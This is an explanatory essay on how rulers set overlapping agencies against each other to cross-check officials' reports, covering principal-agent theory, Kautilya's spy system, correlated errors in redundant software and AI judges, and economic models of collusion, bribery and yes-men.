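# Competing agencies as a ruler's check on his subordinates, and whether AI systems could replace them

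## Why a ruler wants a second report

A ruler learns what his officials do mostly from the officials themselves, who have reasons to distort what they report. One old remedy is to give several agencies the same task, or the same people to watch, and compare their reports. Writers on administration call this duplication redundancy. If one agency fails or lies, another can still inform the ruler. An ancient Indian treatise recommends a version of this, and Franklin Roosevelt, Adolf Hitler, Joseph Stalin and Saddam Hussein all ran governments full of overlapping agencies, with very different results. But an agency strong enough to watch a general is often strong enough to threaten the ruler too. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read, write, judge and act on instructions, can now do much of a watcher's reading. This raises the question of whether several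 models from different developers could give a ruler independent reports without creating new human rivals.

Economists describe a ruler and his official as principal and agent. The principal assigns a task, and the agent who carries it out knows more about how it went. A governor ordered to collect grain knows how much he collected, how much he kept and which villages hid theirs, but the ruler knows only what the governor reports. Kautilya's *Arthashastra*, a Sanskrit work on statecraft, already describes this problem. It divides a king's work into what he sees himself, what he learns from others and what he infers, and it says he must send ministers because his affairs go on in many distant places at once.

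Elected leaders have this problem too, but they also hear from people who don't need a minister's goodwill to keep their jobs. Newspapers print what a ministry left out, opposition members ask questions in parliament, and voters judge the government every few years. An autocrat has usually silenced these people to protect himself, which leaves him with only the official chain, made up of people who are afraid of him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, who spoke from a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara. In 1968 tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square. This time the crowd, which party officials had hastily assembled, jeered. His shock is visible on film, and within four days he and his wife were dead. The episode shows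 that he had not grasped how much the public had turned against him, though it doesn't show how much his own police knew.

His subordinates' fear does not give the ruler the upper hand in this exchange, either. The economist Dennis C. Mueller notes that a dictator may have the authority to imprison or execute his subordinates, who have no such authority over him. Yet Mueller argues that political power, apart from the kind that comes with formal procedure, belongs to those who have information.

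Ronald Wintrobe gave the trap its usual name, the dictator's dilemma, in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less he knows what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalised the dilemma in the *American Journal of Political Science*. In their model a popular ruler always sees public support, while an unpopular one sees it with a probability *q* that rises with repression. A ruler who initially puts the probability that he is popular at *p* should raise it to *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) after seeing support. If he starts at 40 per cent, he should move to 57 per cent when *q* is 0.5 but only 43 per cent when *q* is 0.9. He must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or risk doing nothing when the threat is real. But repression also makes mobilising easier, so a very repressive ruler mobilises, and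 Wintrobe's conclusion that repression breeds insecurity does not hold in general. Partly rigged elections ease the dilemma by revealing some discontent, which can allow more repression. The model covers crowds and an opposition, not officials reporting to a ruler, but the same formula applies to good news from a frightened governor.

### How the truth gets lost on the way up

Even without fear, long chains of command lose information. Control loss is the gap between what a ruler orders or needs to know and what gets through the levels below him. The economist Oliver Williamson gave the standard account in 1967, and *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes it at length and extends it. Williamson assumed that losses compound because no level can restore what the previous one garbled. If each level passes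 on a fraction *a* of the truth, *n* levels pass on *a*ⁿ. When *a* is 90 per cent, the ruler gets 90 per cent through one level, 81 through two, 73 through three and about 53 through six.

A state needs six levels if a million people work at the bottom and every superior has ten subordinates. The ruler could cut the six levels to three by giving each superior a hundred subordinates, and 73 per cent would then arrive, but nobody supervises a hundred people closely. Halving the loss at each level, so that 95 per cent gets through, would do about as well (74 per cent) but may be just as hard.

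Reports can become distorted even when nobody lies. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings down a line. In one case, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's copy of an owl, and the final drawing was a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Gordon Tullock, an American economist who had spent nine years in the State Department's foreign service, called the same thing "whispering down the lane" in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965).

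Self-interest then biases the errors. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a short outline of the theory in his later book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs argues that officials inevitably distort what they send upwards, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also distort orders on the way down, since each reads them to his own benefit. Tullock called the result "bureaucratic free enterprise". Vincent Ostrom, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reprints, describes it as officials setting their own missions, with graft on the side, and fabricating elaborate justifications in case a superior checks.

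The figure of 53 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured it in a real government. The compounding rule is also too strict in one respect, because a minister who knows that a certain mine director always adds a tenth to his output can take the tenth off. From inside the chain, though, the minister often cannot know this. The ruler gets a complete and confidently worded document that is about half wrong, with no mark to show which half. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reserve the word "uncontrollability" for the point where a superior can take no useful action because he lacks the information to diagnose what is wrong.

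Hiring more people to report through the same chain does not solve the ruler's problem. As an Econlib article on experts inside organisations points out, a larger bureaucracy gathers more information in total but transmits it less reliably.

### Early statements of the remedy

The *Arthashastra*, which tradition attributes to an adviser of the emperor Chandragupta Maurya, describes a nearly complete system for cross-checking reports on officials. In R. Shamasastry's 1915 translation, the first into English, the king sets spies on his ministers, priests, army commanders, heir apparent and many other officers. Attendants who carry the royal umbrella or fan watch an officer's public conduct, and spies posing as classmates take the attendants' findings to what the translation calls the institutes of espionage. Cooks, barbers, bath attendants and musicians watch his private life, and a mendicant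 woman carries what they learn to the institutes. The institutes then send their own spies to test the information. When the three sources agree exactly, the king may rely on the report. The institutes and the wandering spies must not know each other.

The agreement has value because the spies are forbidden to know one another, since spies who can talk can also agree on a story. It is odder that the king is to punish the spies in secret or dismiss them if their reports often differ. This makes some sense, because a spy who always disagrees with the others may well be useless. But the king set up three sources to discover disagreement, and a spy who fears punishment for it has good reason to report whatever he guesses the others will say.

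According to an Econlib essay by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, Tullock saw four things a superior could do within the hierarchy: keep the organisation to work that is easy to supervise, delegate only routine tasks, inspect subordinates' work at random and without warning, or accept that they will partly go their own way. They report that he favoured surprise inspections as a way to discourage office politics and keep the cost of monitoring low. A superior who inspects the work himself in effect gets a second report without needing a rival agency, but he can check only as much as he has time for.

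Downs came closer to the idea of a rival agency. He wrote that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels look inefficient, but that top officials need them to judge how much distortion the official channel contains. He also argued that unrestrained conflict at any level of a hierarchy shifts power upwards. Two offices that both claim a task need someone above them to settle the matter, and each will tell him what is wrong with the other. But Downs thought that agencies whose work overlaps may avoid this conflict by ignoring each other, unless someone presses them to coordinate. He also thought that every top official dreads a thorough outside investigation, because he knows how much of what goes on beneath him makes no sense by the organisation's stated goals. If Downs is right, the ruler has a reason to want such an investigation.

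He also saw the drawback. One of the rules he named after himself is that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. The new organisation has levels too, and a watching agency with six levels loses as much information on the way up as the agency it watches.

The best-known defence of duplication is the political scientist Martin Landau's "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), which argues against treating every overlap in government as waste. Landau began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, which did not especially worry the pilot because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Such spare capacity keeps a system running when a part fails. In a passage that the defence-procurement blog Acquisition Talk reprinted in *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*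 (2021), Landau also argued that any plan put into effect is an experiment, and that nobody can learn which course is best from an experiment without a control. A government should therefore pursue several competing strategies simultaneously and keep them separate. Landau wrote that "error could not be detected" in an organisation stripped to the minimum number of parts.

For a ruler, the argument about detection matters more than the one about spare parts. A second report is useful every time it arrives, because it gives him something to check the first against, while a second rudder is useful only when the first one breaks. Unlike rudders, however, agencies have interests. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work had taken the behaviour of agencies as given. He built a model in which a political principal chooses how many agents get a task,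 while the agents choose their own policies or effort and may want something different from the principal. Two such agents can each leave the work to the other.

### Learning the truth and preventing a coup

Rulers duplicate agencies to learn the truth about their subordinates and to stop any of them from seizing power. Writers on the subject often treat these purposes as one. Coup-proofing means arranging armed forces and security services so that none of them can take over. Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing that sets separate armed bodies against one another.

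Counterbalancing can protect a ruler without informing him. If a palace guard and a regular army hate each other, and each expects the other to resist a coup, the ruler is safer even if both lie to him. Conversely, an unarmed audit office can expose a dishonest minister but can't stop an armed coup. So the fact that a ruler kept many rival services and held power until he died naturally is weak evidence that he was well informed.

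The purposes can also conflict. A force meant to deter a coup has to be strong, but creating one is dangerous because the military may well retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to split their coercive forces despite this risk, and finds that much depends on timing. The hostility that keeps two forces from plotting together also gives each a reason to slander the other, which makes their reports on each other unreliable. And a service that is good at finding things out ends up with files on everyone, including the ruler's family. By Mueller's argument about information, this makes the service powerful even if it has no troops.

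### Four steps in a cross-check

When the purpose is to learn the truth, a cross-check has four steps, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. **Separate collection.** Each source has to find things out for itself. If two agencies copy their figures from the same district register, they will repeat the same mistakes, and the ruler will take the repetition for confirmation.
2. **A motive to tell.** The watcher has to gain more by reporting than by keeping quiet. The watched official may pay him for silence, or he may prefer to tell the ruler what the ruler already believes.
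3. **A channel to the ruler.** What the watcher knows has to get past the people it would embarrass.
4. **A ruler who compares and acts.** Somebody has to set the reports side by side, notice where they part, find out why, and do something about it.

Kautilya's scheme does well at keeping the collection of information separate, and it makes some effort to protect the channel that carries the reports. If doorkeepers stop the mendicant woman at the entrance, the *Arthashastra* provides substitutes, including bards and women artisans, who get the message through in cipher, by signs or on the pretext of bringing in musical instruments. But in the recruitment chapter, a minister enlists the spy, pays him, and has him swear loyalty to "the king and myself". Ciphers can't fix this flaw, because the network's main targets are the king's ministers, and one of them pays its spies and swears them in.

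The ruler's own part gets the least attention in theories of duplication, perhaps because their readers were mostly rulers or people who hoped to advise them. Downs does assume that a decision-maker has limited time, can weigh only so many issues at once and can absorb only so much about each. Every added source uses up some of that capacity. A ruler with five services and an hour a day for their reports may read only one of them, probably the one he likes best. His temperament matters as much as his time. If he punishes the first agency that brings him bad news about a favourite, the others will learn of it, and their next reports will all leave such news out.

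## How much a second report adds

Suppose the ruler reads both reports, compares them and punishes nobody for bad news. The value of the second report then depends on how often his agencies go wrong on the same cases. Two sources are independent if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. The error correlation, *r*, measures how far they depart from independence. At 0 their errors have no linear link, and at 1 they always go wrong together.

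### Missed plots

Let each of two agencies miss a plot with probability *p*. When the first has missed one, the chance that the second has missed it as well is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is just *p* when *r* is 0 and rises to certainty when *r* is 1. Multiplying this by *p*, the chance that the first agency misses at all, gives the chance that both miss:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

If each agency misses 20 per cent of plots, both miss the same plot in 4 per cent of cases when their failures are independent (*r* = 0), 12 per cent at *r* = 0.5, and 20 per cent when they fail on exactly the same plots (*r* = 1). A second agency therefore catches four-fifths of the plots the first one misses at *r* = 0, two-fifths at *r* = 0.5, and none at *r* = 1.

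Correlation does proportionally more damage when the agencies are good. If each misses one plot in a hundred, a ruler who assumes independence will multiply the two rates and expect both to miss the same plot one time in ten thousand. At *r* = 0.5, they will both miss about one in two hundred, which is fifty times as many.

### False accusations

Agencies also accuse loyal people. When disloyalty is rare, even a fairly accurate agency can accuse more loyal officials than disloyal ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If 100 of 10,000 officials are disloyal, an agency that catches 80 per cent of the disloyal and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the loyal will name 80 disloyal officials and 990 loyal ones. An official on its list then has only a 7.5 per cent chance of being disloyal.

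| Who accuses | Disloyal officials accused (of 100) | Loyal officials accused (of 9,900) | Chance that an accused official is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Both, *r* = 0 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Both, *r* = 0.5 | 72 | about 545 | 12% |
| Both, one copying the other | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Either one, *r* = 0 | 96 | 1,881 | 5% |

A second independent accusation raises the chance of guilt from 7.5 to 39 per cent, because the two agencies seldom accuse the same loyal man by chance. The accused is still more likely loyal than not. If the second agency copied from the first, the chance stays at 7.5 per cent. A ruler can't tell from one name whether the second agency copied, but he may be able to tell by comparing whole lists. Two independent agencies, each naming about 1,070 men, would have 163 names in common, while a copied list would match the original entirely.

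Even a slight correlation between the agencies' errors makes two accusations much weaker evidence of guilt. If *r* is 0.1 for both kinds of error, the chance of guilt after two accusations falls from 39 per cent to 26, while the share of plots that both agencies miss rises only from 4 per cent to 5.6.

The ruler also has to choose what to do when the agencies disagree. If he acts whenever either one accuses, he catches 96 per cent of the disloyal but punishes 19 per cent of the loyal, which means punishing 1,881 innocent people to catch 96 guilty ones. If he waits until both accuse, he spares nearly all the loyal but leaves 36 disloyal officials in place. Acting on either alarm makes sense where a false alarm does little harm and can be undone, unlike an execution. Swedish State Railways used pairs of separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned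 red whenever the programs disagreed, because a stopped train can start again.

The ruler might do better to use the reports to decide whom to investigate. Of the 163 officials on both lists, 64 are guilty. Another 1,814 appear on just one list, and fewer than 2 per cent of those are guilty, so with limited time he should start with the 163.

All these figures depend on how common disloyalty is. If one official in ten were disloyal, a single accusation would already mean a 47 per cent chance of guilt. A ruler who believes that is the rate, when it is really one in a hundred, will think a very weak accusation shows a nearly even chance of guilt.

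### The effective number of reports

Many reports are figures, such as the size of a harvest or the number of working tanks, and the ruler can average them. The effective number of reports is how many fully independent reports would give an equally accurate average.

Suppose *n* agencies report, each with an error that averages zero over many reports and has variance *s*² (the average of the squared error). The error of their average is the sum of their errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum produces *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth *s*² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which it multiplies another agency's error, each worth *rs*². Dividing by *n*² leaves a variance of

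*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent reports would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Agencies | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

However many agencies the ruler adds, their reports together are never worth more than 1/*r* independent reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this equivalence for experts' estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for yes/no votes.

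High correlations are common enough in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the professional forecasters who answer a quarterly survey now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. These forecasters have no dictator to please, yet their errors one quarter ahead correlate at about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts leaves 84 per cent of the squared error of a single forecast, and fifteen still leaves more than 81 per cent. Language models' judgments can also be highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models were worth about two independent votes.

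The formula assumes that all agencies are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the expression for the average's error still holds, across all groups of a given size, if one uses the average variance and the average covariance. The formula also assumes that the ruler averages the reports. If he has ten reports and believes only the most welcome one, he is relying on a single report that is probably inaccurate.

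The assumption that errors average out to zero is more worrying for a ruler. If every agency overstates the harvest by a tenth every year, their remaining errors may still be unrelated. The formula will then make the combined estimate look more accurate than it is, because the average stays a tenth too high. The ruler also has to know *r*, which he can estimate only from cases where he later learned the truth. He may have dozens of these for harvests but only two or three for plots, and the plots that both agencies missed and that then came to nothing never enter his records. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, failures are too rare for experiments to establish that separate versions fail independently.

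### What makes errors correlate

The most obvious reason a second report may add little is that competing ministries use the same source, such as a district register. Shared training has a subtler effect, because officers from the same academy look for the same signs of disloyalty and overlook the same other signs. Copying is worse than either, because the copyist adds no observation of his own. Kautilya's rule that the king's spies must not know one another guards against copying, but not against a shared register or shared training.

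Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the honest causes of correlation between experts. Each expert weighs several pieces of evidence and forms an opinion with some random error. The correlation between two experts' opinions rises when the pieces of evidence are correlated with each other and when the experts weigh them similarly. If they weigh the same evidence identically, their opinions differ only by random error. Sloppy work adds random error and so lowers the correlation, which means a ruler should not value disagreement for its own sake. The model also covers only how closely opinions match, and two good agencies will often agree because both are right, so the ruler still needs to know how often they agree when they are wrong.

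Fear can have the same effect even when the agencies share no evidence and have no contact. If the governor of a province is the ruler's brother-in-law, two agencies may each find that grain is missing and separately decide not to report it. The ruler cannot tell this deliberate silence from two honest failures to find anything. Fear also biases reports towards clearing the ruler's favourites and accusing people he already dislikes, so adding more frightened agencies will not average the bias out.

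### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of whether separate teams make independent errors comes from software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same critical program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

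Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any books. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

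Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Attending the same university doesn't explain the shared faults, because all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with others.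 Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from one fairly small program, and they did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports a more encouraging finding from the experiment. When Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority's answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single versions.

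In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

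The 1986 result is useful to a ruler because the students worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes, even though they had nothing to gain by hiding the truth and no superior to flatter.

### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. They defined a case's difficulty as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random fail independently on any given case. But nobody knows in advance which case will come up, and one program's failure is evidence that the case is hard, which makes the other program's failure more likely too.

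They illustrate this with two coins that don't affect each other. Under one condition each coin shows tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails on 26 per cent of tosses, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were statistically independent.

With plots the gap can be much wider. Suppose four plots in five are easy, and any agency misses 5 per cent of them, while the fifth is hard and any agency misses it 80 per cent of the time. Each agency then misses 20 per cent overall, as before. Both miss 0.25 per cent of the easy plots and 64 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent of all plots, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.56, even if the agencies never communicate. In general, the share of cases both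 miss exceeds *p*² by the variance of the difficulty, so two agencies of this kind err independently only if every case is equally hard. A plot could be hard in this sense even if it is widely known, for example when the ruler's own son leads it.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated that, for one invented but plausible distribution of difficulty, a designer would need seventeen versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if versions failed independently. Adding versions or agencies can even make an error more likely. If 60 per cent of possible agencies would get a particular case wrong, a single agency errs 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three 65 per cent and a majority of five 68 per cent.

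A second report adds most when it comes from an agency that finds different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns, which can be negative. Suppose army plots and court plots each make up a fifth of all plots. One agency misses 80 per cent of army plots and 5 per cent of all others, while a second misses 80 per cent of court plots and 5 per cent of all others. Each agency misses 20 per cent of plots overall, but fewer than 2 per cent escape both, compared with 4 per cent if their failures were independent.

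Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a fortunate pattern in a real system. They also warn that an unusual method may be a worse one, and that using it can make the pair worse. The first formula gives a rough idea of how much competence a ruler could give up in a second agency for the sake of independence. If his first agency misses 20 per cent of plots, adding a second that also misses 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 12 per cent undetected. An independent second agency that misses 40 per cent leaves only 8 per cent undetected, and one that misses 60 per cent leaves the same 12 per cent as the correlated agency.

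## Why rival watchers inform, and when they keep silent

Unlike the students who wrote those 27 programs, a ruler's watchers usually gain or lose by what he hears, which can help or hurt the ruler. A treasurer who wants a governor's job will look hard for missing grain and bring the evidence himself. He may also keep quiet in exchange for a share of the grain, or invent a theft. Economists have modeled all three choices, and which one he makes depends largely on what he gains from each.

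### Opposed interests

A ruler can sometimes get the truth from a single self-interested man. Suppose a governor has ten granaries and wants the ruler to think they are full. He can keep a granary shut, but he can't make an empty one look full. If he opens seven, a suspicious ruler should assume the other three are empty. A governor with ten full granaries will therefore open all ten. One with nine full granaries will open all nine, since opening eight would make the ruler think only eight were full. The same reasoning applies to any smaller number.

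This reasoning only works for a ruler who knows how many granaries there are and what the governor wants him to believe. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that such a ruler may not need competing informants. A less informed ruler will take seven full granaries as good news, and a second informant won't generally correct him, because two officials who both want the stocks to look high will both hide the empty granaries. Competition can help him if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as full disclosure when, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known. For example, a rival for the governor's post will show the ruler any empty granaries, and if there are none, the governor will show him that they are all full.

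An official often can't prove what he tells the ruler, for example about how large an army the border needs. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) covers experts who know the truth perfectly but want to sway the decision. A single expert withholds a good deal. Consulting a second expert after the first always helps if their biases are opposed, like those of a general and a finance minister, but never if both lean the same way, like two generals who want a bigger army. Even opposed experts don't reveal the whole truth unless the debate continues and they can rebut each other.

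A second like-minded expert adds nothing in Krishna and Morgan's model, whereas the formula for the effective number of reports gives a second report some value unless its errors match the first's completely. The experts in Krishna and Morgan's model make no errors, so there is nothing to average out. Two real generals may have seen different stretches of the border, so the ruler can learn from the second general's observations even if he learns nothing from that general's opinion.

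Opposed interests also affect how hard people look. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explain why it can be cheaper to employ two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose a ruler may dismiss a general, promote him or leave him where he is. There may be evidence against the general, evidence in his favour, or both. Searching for either kind costs the searcher 6 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The ruler dismisses the general if he receives only unfavourable evidence, promotes him if he receives only favourable evidence, and otherwise leaves him in place. He can't see how hard anyone searched, so he pays only when the findings lead him to dismiss or promote the general.

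A neutral investigator who searches one side earns his reward 40 per cent of the time. If he also searches the other side, he may find something that cancels out his first discovery, so his chance of a reward rises only to 48 per cent. He will make the second search only if the reward is at least 75. If the ruler instead uses two advocates, one for each side, each earns a reward when he finds something and the other doesn't. That happens 24 per cent of the time, so a reward of 25 covers each advocate's costs. On average, the ruler pays 36 for the neutral investigator and 12 for the two advocates. The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide one side's evidence whenever he finds evidence on both.

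This arrangement needs an advocate on each side, but at a dictator's court it may be hard to find one for the defense. Many people will volunteer to accuse a general of treason, but anyone who defends him can look like a traitor too.

### The price of silence

A watcher may also sell his silence. Suppose a governor will lose 70 if an inspector exposes him, and the inspector will gain 40 by doing so. Any bribe between 40 and 70 leaves both of them better off, and the ruler hears nothing. Now suppose there are two inspectors, and either can expose the governor on his own and earn 40. The governor must pay each of them at least 40, or 80 in total, so bribing both would leave him worse off than losing the 70.

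Jean Tirole's 1986 work on hierarchies started the economic study of secret deals between supervisors and the people they supervise. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, describe it as treating these deals as binding, although no court would enforce them. Trust, long acquaintance and the threat of violence can all make people keep a secret promise. Angelucci and Russo quote a fraud examiner's case in which a supervisor credited workers with overtime they hadn't worked and took the money back as a kickback.

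The ruler can prevent a deal by paying inspectors more to report than the governor would pay for their silence. In this example, a single inspector needs a reward above 70, while two need only a little over 35 each. The ruler could save money by paying 40 only to whoever reports first. Each inspector could still earn the full 40 by reporting first, so the governor would have to offer each of them that much, which comes to more than the 70 he would save. But the two inspectors together can now earn only 40 from the ruler. If they trust each other, they can accept 25 each from the governor, who would pay 50 in total to save 70.

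Dividing information among the inspectors can also help. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can guard against capture, in which a firm wins over its regulator. Their result assumes that regulators make only safe offers, ones the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. To adapt the example, suppose some governors have 70 to lose and others only 45. An inspector who has seen half the books can't tell which kind he faces, so if he wants to be sure the governor will agree, he will ask for no more than 45. A reward just above 45 is then enough to keep him honest. An inspector who had seen all the books could ask the governors with more to lose for up to 70.

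The governor may also pay the inspector in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. A ruler may find the advance payment harder to uncover, because an inspector who never opened the books can truthfully swear that he found nothing wrong. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is inexpensive and likely to produce information.

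The governor may be able to afford to bribe even the two inspectors who were too expensive before, if he deals with them year after year. Suppose he steals 60 a year and pays each of them 25 at the end of every year. An inspector who exposes him earns 40 once and gives up all the payments. If *d* is the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next, an inspector who keeps silent receives 25/(1 − *d*) on average, which exceeds 40 once *d* is above 0.375. A ruler can lower *d* by moving inspectors often, but they will then know less about the provinces they inspect.

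The inspectors may have their own reasons to keep the theft quiet. Perhaps both approved the governor's accounts last year and would look like fools or accomplices if it came out. If each would lose more than 5 from exposure, their net gain from reporting drops below 35, and the governor can afford to bribe both. For him to afford to bribe three inspectors, each would have to lose more than about 17, and for ten, more than 33. If each would lose 40 or more, any number of inspectors will keep silent without a bribe or an agreement.

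### Rewards and false accusations

The ruler could offer a reward too large for any governor to match, but this would give an inspector a reason to accuse innocent people, or to threaten them with an accusation and take their money. Angelucci and Russo point out that a bribe for silence reduces what a lazy or dishonest official gains from his misconduct, since he has to share it, while extortion punishes honest officials. If an inspector charges every governor 45 for a good report, whether or not anything is missing, a governor saves nothing by being honest and the ruler learns nothing from the report.

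In the same example, large rewards encourage false accusations. Suppose the ruler believes half of all false accusations and fines the inspector 50 for each one he detects. With a reward of 40, a false accusation earns 20 on average and costs 25, so it doesn't pay. With a reward of 71, which a lone inspector needs to refuse the governor's bribe, a false accusation earns 35.50 and still costs only 25. The lone inspector will then report the guilty and the innocent alike. Two inspectors who each earn 40 have no reason to take the bribe or to lie. The second inspector's main benefit may be that he lets the ruler offer smaller rewards.

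Rewards are especially harmful when disloyalty is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 officials, each agency wrongly accused 10 per cent of the loyal. If generous rewards raise that to 20 per cent, the chance that an accused official is guilty falls from 7.5 to 3.9 per cent. For an official accused independently by two agencies, it falls from 39 to 14 per cent.

These problems are worse when the ruler can't check the evidence. Angelucci and Russo contrast an earlier model, in which reports are fully verifiable and collusion and extortion do no harm, with Tirole's conclusion that entirely unverifiable reports are useless. They are more optimistic about a supervisor whom the ruler appoints before the official starts work. The ruler pays both men when the task visibly succeeds, so the supervisor wants the official to work hard. He promises not to extort money from the official, who would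 have no reason to make an effort if he expected extortion. A supervisor who arrives after the work is done can't influence it, so he reports whatever pays him most.

For this to work, the ruler must be able to see success for himself, and the supervisor must be able to keep his promise. It works better for canals than for loyalty, because the ruler can check whether a canal carries water, but a year without a coup may mean either that the general was loyal or that he wasn't ready to attempt one.

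### Telling the ruler what he believes

A watcher may mislead a ruler without being bribed, by reporting what he thinks the ruler already believes. Economists call this pandering, and it can arise from an effort to reward good work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms in which a supervisor judges workers subjectively. A supervisor who can compare their reports only with his own opinion will reward the ones that match it. A worker can then earn more by finding out what his supervisor thinks than by finding out the truth. Pay that doesn't depend on the report removes this temptation, but it also removes the reason to work hard. Prendergast showed that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay so that workers report honestly.

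Adding watchers doesn't help if they all shift their reports towards what the ruler already believes. Suppose the true harvest is 80, the ruler thinks it is 120, and each watcher moves his report three-quarters of the way from his own count to the ruler's figure. A watcher who counts 80 will report 110, and the average of ten or a hundred such reports will also be about 110. If the ruler knows how far the watchers have moved, he can work back to 80. If he thinks they have moved only halfway, he will arrive at 100. If they simply report his own figure of 120, he can't work out the true one.

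It seems a ruler could avoid being told what he wants to hear by keeping his opinion to himself until the reports are in. The blog post *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias draws this conclusion from Prendergast's model and adds that, if teamwork had no benefits, a boss should also stop his employees from discussing their estimates. Paying them for agreeing with one another would lead each to guess what the others will say, as Kautilya's spies would have found. Yet real bosses with yes men usually make their views plain and encourage everyone to talk. The post suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who would think less of them if their subordinates disagreed. The second reason may apply to a minister. A dictator has no boss, but his subordinates may already know his opinion from his speeches about the record harvest.

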